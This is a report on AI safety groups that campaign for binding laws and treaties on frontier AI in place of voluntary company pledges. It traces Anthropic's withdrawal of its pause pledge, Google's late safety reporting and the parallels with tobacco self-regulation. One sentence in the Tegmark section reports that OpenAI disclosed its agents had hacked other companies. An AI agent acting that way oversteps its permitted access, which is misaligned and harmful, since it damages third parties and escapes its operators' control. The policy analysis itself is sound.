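# AI safety groups that want binding rules and treaties instead of company pledges

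## The groups, and the company pledges they want replaced by law

A small number of companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Since 2023 most of them have publicly promised to test these systems, guard them and, in some circumstances, hold them back. No law obliges the companies to keep these promises, which are called pledges or voluntary commitments. Four non-profit groups, PauseAI, ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think pledges are the wrong way to manage a danger that they believe could end human life. They do not trust the companies to restrain themselves, and want governments to impose binding rules, meaning legal requirements with a body that enforces them and penalties for breach. Defenders of pledges answer that a company can start keeping one at once and can revise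 it as the science changes.

### What the companies have promised

The Biden administration obtained the first joint set of pledges in July 2023 from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight pledges. The companies would test their systems for security before release, partly with independent experts, and share what they learned about managing risks. They would protect unreleased model weights (a trained model's learned numbers) from theft and make it easy for outsiders to report flaws. They would also develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-made content, report publicly on what each system can and cannot do, study harms to society such as bias, and build AI to help address problems like cancer and climate change.

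Most of these pledges commit companies to an activity without requiring a particular result. A company that tested a model, found it dangerous and released it anyway would still have kept its pledge to test. In the same document, the administration said it was drafting an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation, so it was not offering the pledges as a substitute for law.

The pledges that sixteen organisations made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 go further. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a company's written policy on which safeguards it will apply as its models grow more capable. In it, each company had to name the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how it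 chose them, and say what it would do when a model reached one. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold.

That is a promise to stop on paper, but each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate", and decides whether a model has crossed them. It may also change its approach later if it publishes its reasons. The signatories justified this freedom by the evolving state of the science. That is reasonable, since a threshold set in 2024 could mean little two years later, but the same freedom lets a company change a threshold as its models get close to it.

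Some safety frameworks are older than the Seoul summit. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, after working on it with the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit close to the leading companies. The policy is to test models for dangerous capabilities as the models grow, and to require stronger safeguards when tests find such capabilities. Wasil (2023), a critic, describes the first version, since changed, in *Voluntary commitments insufficient to end race to godlike AI*. Under that version, Anthropic planned to test at least once for every 400% increase in the computing power behind its models. Once it had systems that raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, it would describe how it meant to control still more dangerous ones. A framework can also contain a pause pledge, a promise to stop training or releasing models if safeguards fall behind capabilities.

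The terms of these three kinds of pledge set no penalty for breaking them and give no outside body the power to enforce them.

### Who the groups are and what they demand

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014. It has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe and works through open letters, policy advice, grants and a Safety Index that grades AI companies. FLI's *Finances* puts its 2025 spending at $46.2 million, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities. Its largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, who made an unconditional gift in 2021. FLI refuses money from governments and from companies that seek to build artificial general intelligence. This policy now excludes Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, although Musk paid for FLI's first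 research grants.

FLI's demands have become stricter over time. In an open letter in March 2023, it asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the most advanced model. More than 30,000 people signed. This was primarily a request for voluntary restraint, with a government moratorium (a legal halt until stated conditions are met) as the fallback. By October, Tegmark (2023) was asking US senators for rules similar to drug regulation in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*. Developers would need an independent audit and a licence before deployment, and would have to prove that a system was suitable. Systems that nobody could control would not get a licence.

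Two years later the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. Its *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* would keep the ban in place until scientists broadly agree that developers can build such systems safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports building them. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted over 50,000 signatories in autumn 2025, including five Nobel laureates.

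The demand for licensing continues alongside the demand for a prohibition. Twenty-two countries declared in September 2026 that AI must stay under human control, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. Writing as FLI's president, Aguirre (2026) responded in *Statement* by asking every country to require licences before both development and release, impose liability that includes criminal liability for executives, exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements from the market, and halt the most dangerous capabilities. He singled out recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

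ControlAI is the lobbyist of the four groups. Andrea Miotti founded and runs it, and it was publishing policy proposals by October 2023. According to its *About Us* page, it drafts bills, briefs politicians and makes videos, and is a non-profit company in Britain and a 501(c)(4) in the United States, a tax status that permits extensive lobbying. Its entry in the German Bundestag's lobby register lists donations as its main source of funds in 2025. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another "warning shot". The group seeks national bans as a step towards a treaty.

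PauseAI organises street protests. Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold to start it in Utrecht in May 2023, and its first action, according to its *About Us*, was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. It held protests in thirteen countries before the Seoul summit. In June 2025 it protested outside Google DeepMind's London office over what it considered broken safety commitments. National organisations such as PauseAI US run their own campaigns. PauseAI has far less money than FLI, and has put its total resources since 2023 at about $600,000.

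PauseAI wants the pause set by a treaty that includes every UN member state, with an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to approve large training runs. In the October 2024 version of its proposal, PauseAI (2024) wanted to bar developers from training models more powerful than GPT-4 unless they could guarantee safety. A model would count as more powerful if it had over 10<sup>12</sup> parameters, if its training took over 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (a FLOP is one basic calculation), or if its developers could expect it to outperform GPT-4. Commercial models passed that limit long ago. In the February 2025 version, PauseAI (2025) asks for a "temporary pause" on training the most powerful general systems, and the headline demand no longer mentions GPT-4.

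MIRI is the oldest group. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, and for most of its history it relied on donations and did technical research on how to make a superintelligence safe. Its leaders now think nobody is close to knowing how, and its Technical Governance Team studies how states could prevent attempts to build one. David Abecassis, a member of the team, says MIRI wants an immediate and decisive halt to advancing general AI. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, MIRI considers having governments only prepare the means to shut down research later, but advises against it because it thinks the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer in time.

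The groups therefore disagree partly about timing and partly about which AI development may continue. FLI would let companies go on building powerful systems under licence, but would ban superintelligence and some dangerous capabilities. MIRI would halt frontier development at its current level. PauseAI would let it resume once humanity can build the systems safely and keep them under democratic control, and accepts that this may never happen. ControlAI differs most in tactics, since it starts with individual legislatures.

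### The argument they share

ControlAI set out the groups' common case in October 2023, just before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) begin by saying that the danger comes from scaling, which means building ever larger, more autonomous and more opaque systems. They rely heavily on evidence from the industry itself. The heads of three leading companies had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%.

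To show how competition weakens pledges, Wasil imagines a Company A that needs two years to learn how to control its new system, while Company B is two months behind. If A stops, B overtakes it, so A will feel pressure to carry on whatever its policy requires. Nothing outside the company forces it to keep its pledge, because it can withdraw the pledge itself. Miotti and Wasil point out that Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center had themselves written an exception that let a company depart from its policy if it judged that a rival was creating unacceptable risk. They conclude that only a rule that binds all the rivals at once removes the pressure.

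Their objections to responsible scaling policies do not all depend on competition. They complain that:

- development continues until someone shows that a model is dangerous, whereas in other high-risk industries the company must first show that it is safe;
- nobody outside the company supervises it or holds it to account;
- the safeguards for very advanced systems do not exist yet;
- a company need not say what it will do when it finds a danger;
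- the tests cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of.

The companies that signed the Seoul pledge at least partly addressed the fourth complaint by promising to set out procedures in advance and to stop in the extreme case. The other four complaints still largely applied after Seoul.

In place of pledges, Miotti and Wasil propose a worldwide cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP on training runs, a tenth of PauseAI's later figure. Only a single international laboratory could exceed it. A company working below the cap but above a lower danger threshold would need a licence, which would require proving its system safe before building it. Miotti and Wasil concede that AI experts do not know how to produce such proof. Until someone learns how, the licensing requirement would work much like a second ban, which matters for anyone who supports licences as the moderate option.

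The argument has a gap when it moves from companies to countries. A national ban binds only that country's companies and leaves their foreign rivals free, so the reasoning about Company A also applies to governments. PauseAI acknowledges that it does not expect countries to give up a competitive advantage for long unless others do the same. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of MIRI argues directly for a treaty, on the ground that a superintelligence built anywhere threatens people everywhere. Yet PauseAI also wants the United States to pause right away. Miotti and Wasil wanted one major country to move first and most of the major AI powers to join a treaty within a year of the 2023 summit, but no such treaty followed.

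The groups' argument also depends heavily on its opening premise that AI could cause human extinction. Someone who expects serious accidents from AI, but not extinction, can accept the groups' points about competition and revocable promises and still want only ordinary regulation, with inspectors and fines.

### How far the campaigns have reached

ControlAI has the most measurable record. According to an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, the group began approaching British parliamentarians in December 2024 with no contacts among them. (ControlAI says the briefings began in November.) By 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, 125 had signed its statement, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About three full-time staff did the work, and nearly half of the politicians who were not yet supporters when they met ControlAI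 later signed.

In the assessment, lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI's campaign with eight other British campaigns on speed, staffing and starting advantages, and judged it among the fastest and cheapest. They declared a conflict of interest because both belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and whose founders include ControlAI staff. ControlAI also supplied much of the data and commented on the draft.

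Their comparison favours ControlAI less when it covers only members of the House of Commons. ControlAI had about 46 MPs after sixteen months, or roughly three a month. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, gained 192 in five and a half years, which is the same pace. The People's Pledge, which sought a referendum on EU membership, gained 87 in a year, though it had a sympathetic press and a cause that most voters already backed. ControlAI's pace is still impressive because few politicians had heard of its idea when it started. However, signing a statement commits a politician to much less than voting does.

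ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which the politicians signed, warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security and asks for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but it doesn't call for a ban or a treaty. A better measure of support for the full demand came in September 2026, when more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back Labour MP Alex Sobel's bill against superintelligence and to seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that 15 former ministers were among those who signed, and that the government refused.

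Using public records for late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and their co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. They note that the comparison is uneven because ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers.

The campaign is newer abroad. In Canada, one ControlAI employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. Several parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed, and in 2026 the group opened a Canadian campaign for a prohibition. In the United States, it briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 offices over a similar period. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and his allies launched a proposal in Congress to ban superintelligence, as Wu (2026) reported in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, according to Global News' *AI 'superintelligence'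 ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026).

The groups have also found allies with little else in common. FLI, ControlAI and PauseAI all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) in March, alongside the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. MIRI is not among the organisations on its front page.

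On 5 November 2026, Michael Kleinman, FLI's head of US policy, issued a statement on the US midterm Senate results, titled *The pro-human movement is winning*.

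## Have AI companies kept their safety pledges?

### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

PauseAI held what it billed as its biggest protest to date in London on 30 June 2025, over a late and incomplete safety report from Google. On 25 March, Google had let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguably the most capable model then available, without publishing anything about its safety testing. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* describes what followed. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini said there was no model card (a document on how a developer built and tested a model) because the release was "experimental". On 9 April, Google would not tell Fortune magazine whether the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, had examined the model. The model card came out on 16 April and did not mention outside testing. On 28 April, Google added a reference to external testers,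 but neither that version nor the technical reports it published up to June named them.

Sixty UK lawmakers then signed an open letter, which PauseAI published in August. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that the letter called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Google replied on 29 August that it was meeting its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It said its models go through rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through them.

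Whether Google broke its word depends on the promise in question. The text that the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced contains three relevant promises.

| What Google promised at Seoul | What Google did | Was it a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Assess a model's risks before deploying it, and consider outside tests "as appropriate" | Said it had tested the model before release; PauseAI offers no evidence that it had not | None shown |
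| Report publicly on what a model can and cannot do, and on how the company is carrying out its pledges | Published a six-page model card after 22 days and a longer report in late June | Depends on the wording |
| Explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments help to assess the risks | Declined to answer in April, mentioned unnamed testers later that month and named AISI in August | The clearest case |

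PauseAI reads the text in much the same way. It says Google broke the first promise in spirit and the third explicitly. The words "if at all" mean that a company could keep the third promise by saying that no outsiders took part. Yet for five months Google did not say whether a government had tested the model, even when reporters asked. Naming AISI also does not explain how AISI took part. Google's best defence is that the promise sets no deadline and does not say the explanation must be public, although it comes under a heading about transparency to outsiders.

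The complaint about the late model card is weaker. The Seoul text sets no deadline for reports and does not define deployment, so Google could describe a public release as an experiment. That is a poor excuse, since a model anyone can use poses the same risks whatever the company calls it, but the text does not rule it out. The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public gets access, publish safety reports on a set timetable, and name its testers and the dates of their tests.

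Nolan notes that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's, and that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". The Seoul pledges cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so OpenAI had an argument for not publishing a report, but OpenAI itself decided whether GPT-4.1 qualified.

### How companies scored on the White House pledges

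In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that had signed the White House pledges by July 2024. They divided the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company earned a point for each indicator if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator describes. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the rest.

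The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies did worst on protecting unreleased model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven of them scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, which does not match its scores for individual companies.) The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34%, which is surprising because a reward works only if people know about it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, but all sixteen companies published what their models can do, which also helps their marketing. The highest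 average, 92% for watermarks and similar marks, is inflated because companies that make no audio or images got those points automatically.

A company that guards its model weights well but says nothing about it scores zero, even though only one of the eight pledges required companies to publish anything. The 53% score is therefore not the share of promises that companies kept. A company may also have good security reasons for saying nothing. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company met each of the security indicators, so the others could probably disclose more. The scoring is generous elsewhere. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also don't show whether a company would have done the same things without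 a pledge.

The study shows that, well over a year after the first companies signed, outsiders could not confirm about half of what the companies had promised. This is stronger evidence for the groups' complaint that nobody supervises the pledges than for a claim that companies have widely broken them.

### How Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge

Anthropic's pause pledge is a better test of whether companies keep their pledges, because it was fairly specific and could have been very expensive to keep. The 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each requiring stricter safeguards than the one below. Models at the time were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself.

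Anthropic (2023) pledged to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards. It added in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's ideas on the subject, Anthropic said it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and called the pause pledge perhaps its most notable part.

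The policy also had the escape clause that Miotti and Wasil had pointed out. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the website of the research organisation GovAI, traces how the clause grew. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. The opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

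Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the general pledge to pause. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. Security strong enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model is now only a recommendation for the industry, and the company says of such recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

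Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no rival is close. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead.
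- There is strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is when competition would put the most pressure on safety.

In place of the pause pledge, Anthropic will publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress towards them. It will also publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review a report only if it covers a model at the level just described and leaves out information a safety researcher would need. Anthropic issued version 3.1 on 2 April.

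Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The first is that tests did not produce the clear warnings it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available before such trials finish.

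The second reason is political. Anthropic had hoped governments would act as models crossed its thresholds, but they turned towards competitiveness and growth instead. The company describes the political climate as anti-regulatory.

The third is that companies may be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which said that meeting its own highest standard for protecting model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to make them easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

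Anthropic's explanation centers on competition. It argues in the policy that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Yet Anthropic also says in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". By Anthropic's account, then, it withdrew the pledge before it had to choose between falling behind and releasing a model in breach of it.

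### Did the pledge do any good, and did Anthropic break it?

Anthropic said in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy that it would update the policy periodically, and compared the work to "building the airplane while flying it". A policy written when language models were mostly chatbots would be a poor guide to systems that now write and run code by themselves.

A stronger defence is that the pledge improved safety inside the company. Anthropic wanted it to make safeguards a condition of launching a model, so that a large and growing staff would treat them as urgent. Anthropic says this worked. To meet the ASL-3 standard, it built increasingly accurate programs, called classifiers, that screen users' requests and the model's answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It switched on the ASL-3 protections in May 2025, although it couldn't be sure that its models had crossed the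 threshold for requiring them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the pledge's first version.

Most of this is Anthropic's own account, and nobody can know what it would have built without the policy. But the protections exist, and a company with no written threshold could easily have put them off while the evidence was unclear. Anthropic kept its promise at this level, where it says the protections came at a reasonable cost, but withdrew the promise before reaching levels where they might have cost too much.

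Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably. Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force a pause. They think an honest statement of what the company will do is better than a promise it would not keep, and they value the new risk reports, which also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own pledges without adding similar reports. They also say they had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would actually pause, which helps the groups' case, especially coming from analysts who are fairly sympathetic to the company.

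Critics object mainly to how Anthropic's staff had presented the policy. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomes Anthropic's honesty in announcing the change early but says the company broke promises that people had relied on. The post quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, rebuking someone who doubted that the policy made clear when the company would pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to its commitments. Hubinger answers that he was describing where the lines were, not promising that they would never move.

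Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy allows the company to cross a threshold first, which the old escape clause did not. As thezvi points out, that clause applied when a rival had crossed a threshold or was about to, so that Anthropic would add little to the danger. It also required Anthropic to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation.

Anthropic's policy allowed the company to revise it. But a promise that its maker can cancel when keeping it becomes expensive gives people no protection when they would need it, as Miotti and Wasil had warned.

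MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote that he would "probably feel pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in the policy, and asked people to remember that he had been right to call it empty. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommended that Anthropic reverse the change and restore the credibility of its commitments. FLI evidently thinks a company's pledge is still worth having while it campaigns for a law.

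Anthropic's main reason for the change is also the premise of all four groups. In Wasil's hypothetical example, Company A would not stop because Company B would overtake it, and Anthropic now says much the same about itself. Anthropic also writes that the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate, possibly through national regulation. Until that happens, Anthropic thinks it can do more good by staying at the frontier, while the groups think that staying there intensifies the race. The groups can fairly cite the episode as evidence that competition keeps companies from stopping on their own. It is weaker evidence that binding rules will solve the problem, because Anthropic says governments have been slow to adopt even modest ones.

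### The AI Safety Index

FLI's index, published in July 2026, looks at whether other companies have retreated too. FLI gathered evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the evidence, though not every expert graded every area. FLI averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for safety frameworks |
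|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

(One sentence in the index gives OpenAI a C+, but both of its scorecards give a C.)

The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. According to Future of Life Institute reviewers, OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and Google DeepMind has in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and another reviewer, says on the Future of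 Life Institute website that companies now plan to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe. Anthropic's policy does not say that, but it does allow the company to go ahead with a risky model partly because rivals' models are also dangerous, if it explains its reasoning and its board and oversight trust approve.

The grades warrant some caution because FLI, the advocacy group that publishes them, also chose the indicators, the companies and the panel. One indicator is whether a company endorsed FLI's call to prohibit superintelligence, so the scores partly measure agreement with FLI. FLI also keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how far the reviewers disagreed. The finding about pause pledges is more reliable than the grades because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a company's framework, and Anthropic openly acknowledges its own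 change.

The companies remain open to a pause. Future of Life Institute notes that in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But these offers would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on the same verifiable terms. None of the three companies has promised to pause first, and their proposals do not define what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

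## Do pledges delay law? Max Tegmark's comparison with tobacco

Max Tegmark of FLI compared AI companies with cigarette makers at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The Guardian's *Big Tech Has Distracted the World from the Existential Risk of AI* (2024) reports his two arguments, the first of which is about distraction. Tegmark said journals linked smoking to lung cancer in 1955, but regulation took until 1980 because the industry made a "huge push" to draw attention elsewhere. He thought the same was happening with AI. Only one of the summit's three high-level groups dealt directly with safety, and it covered privacy and jobs as well as catastrophe.

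Tegmark's second argument is that a company's leader has limited power to change its course. If a tobacco chief executive came to feel the business was wrong, Tegmark said, the company would replace him. He concluded that safety will come first only if government sets standards for everybody. This resembles Wasil's story of Company A and Company B, except that the pressure comes from a company's owners instead of its rivals.

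Only the first argument is about delay, and Tegmark applied it to lobbying in general. Tobacco history helps to answer the narrower question of whether pledges delay law, because the cigarette companies made pledges too.

Tegmark has also compared AI companies with sandwich shops. At Davos in January 2026, he said the United States regulates AI companies less than sandwich shops, according to Digital Watch's *Town Hall* (2026). He said a health inspector who finds 53 rats in a kitchen can stop the owner from selling sandwiches, but not from selling AI "girlfriends" to 12-year-olds or building superintelligence. He repeated the point in July in a Democracy Now! interview, *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked other companies. There he called for AI companies to prove their products safe before release, as drug companies must.

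The line is an exaggeration, because general laws already apply to AI. Wildeford recalls in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that US regulators used a 1991 law to fine a political consultant $6 million for robocalls that used a clone of President Biden's voice. Tegmark is right that no US statute requires official approval before a company releases a frontier model. But health inspectors can look for clear signs of a problem, such as rats, while AI has no equally clear test for catastrophic risk, so a regulator would often have to approve models on weak evidence or refuse nearly all of them.

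### What voluntary codes did for cigarette companies

Tegmark's dates are wrong. In December 1953, the heads of all but one of the major US cigarette companies, frightened by two studies linking smoking to lung cancer, met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. (PBS's *A Council of War* dates the meeting to 15 December, and Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* to the 14th.) With the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, they set up a research committee to insist that nobody had proved smoking caused disease. This supports what Tegmark says about distraction, but the companies campaigned to cast doubt on the evidence and did not promise restraint.

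The pledge came in 1964, after a US government committee concluded that smoking was a health hazard and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed compulsory warnings. Nine cigarette makers announced an advertising code, which TIME described that year as "a clear attempt to forestall, or at least to soften" the FTC's controls. The companies would stop advertising in college newspapers, drop athletes' testimonials and use no models who looked under 25. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, they hired a former governor of New Jersey to run the code and let him fine violators up to $100,000.

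On paper, the tobacco code was stricter than the AI pledges, which have no outside enforcer and no fines, but it still failed. Richards, Tye and Fischer, in *The tobacco industry's code of advertising in the United States*, reviewed 32 years of cigarette advertising and found that companies regularly broke the code's main provisions. The industry quietly dismantled the enforcement system soon after adopting the code, but kept citing the code as a reason not to regulate its marketing.

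But the American code did not delay law for long. In 1965 Congress passed a law requiring a warning on every cigarette packet from January 1966. The FTC had wanted the warnings to start a year earlier and to appear in advertisements too. EBSCO describes the law as a compromise with the industry. The code may therefore have helped to weaken it, though the companies were also lobbying Congress directly.

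The history of tobacco regulation in Britain fits Tegmark's account better than his own example does. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri, 2025) describes how British governments relied for decades on voluntary agreements that the industry regularly broke. The first agreement, in 1972, put "health hints" on packets, such as advice to leave a long stub. Warnings did not become compulsory until 1991, 29 years after the Royal College of Physicians reported on the dangers of smoking. They became compulsory only because of a European directive that Margaret Thatcher's government had opposed.

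Gilmore and her colleagues also cite a 1989 planning document, written for a major UK-based tobacco company, which shows that the companies knew voluntary agreements did not work. The companies promoted them to head off effective regulation and gain credibility with governments. Documents from Lebanon show similar motives. *The tobacco industry's thwarting of marketing restrictions and health warnings in Lebanon* quotes one in which the planners hoped that voluntary concessions would settle the matter "for many years to come".

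India shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of a voluntary code. Yadav and Glantz (2022), in *Tobacco industry thwarts ad ban legislation in India in the 1990s*, analysed 103 internal industry documents. The health ministry had a bill ready in 1994, but Parliament did not pass a similar law until 2003. During those years, the cigarette companies promoted a voluntary advertising code, but they also lobbied ministers, enlisted a British diplomat, paid retired judges for opinions that a ban was unconstitutional, and helped delay an expert report by nearly five years. India also had three prime ministers between 1996 and 1998. The code may not have been the most important part of the companies' campaign.

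Tobacco companies often used this tactic. In *How Does the Tobacco Industry Attempt to Influence Marketing Regulations?*, Savell, Gilmore and Fooks (2014) reviewed 48 articles and counted 18 cases of companies developing or promoting voluntary codes. Only direct lobbying was more common, with 23 cases. The count doesn't measure how often the tactic worked.

The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty binds the countries that ratify it to protect health policy from the tobacco industry. Under its guidelines, they should reject "non-binding or non-enforceable agreements" with tobacco companies. *A thematic analysis of tobacco industry responses to the Scottish Government's consultation* puts the number of ratifying countries at 181. Binding rules have also been slow to take effect. The treaty calls for comprehensive advertising bans, but only 48 countries had complete ones by 2018, according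 to Yadav and Glantz.

### Tobacco companies denied the danger, and AI companies advertise it

Kayser-Bril (2026) thinks the comparison is wrong because AI companies do the opposite of what tobacco companies did. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making, he says tobacco companies asked for more research whenever anyone found harm, while leaders of AI companies announce that their products might end civilisation. He thinks these announcements distract politicians from proven harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, and suggest that only the companies can control what they have made.

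Kayser-Bril's main example is awkward for FLI because it is FLI's own letter of March 2023, which Elon Musk signed and no AI company obeyed. He adds that in September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules American companies had accepted. By his account, she was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act a few months later.

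Tegmark had answered a version of this charge at Seoul, saying it would be "quite 4D chess" for Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to avoid regulation by telling everybody that AI could kill them. That is a good answer to the claim that companies invented the danger to escape all rules. The claim is also weakened by the fact that many of the people raising the alarm, such as Geoffrey Hinton, do not run AI companies. But Tegmark's answer does not address the possibility that a company sincerely fears extinction and still finds the subject useful, because rules about future catastrophes may cost it less today than rules about its current products.

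Kayser-Bril offers a sequence of events and a plausible motive, but he has no internal documents like those that exposed the cigarette companies. His objection weakens Tegmark's comparison more than it weakens the case against pledges, because he too thinks the companies offered voluntary rules while law was getting weaker.

### Does self-regulation reduce support for law?

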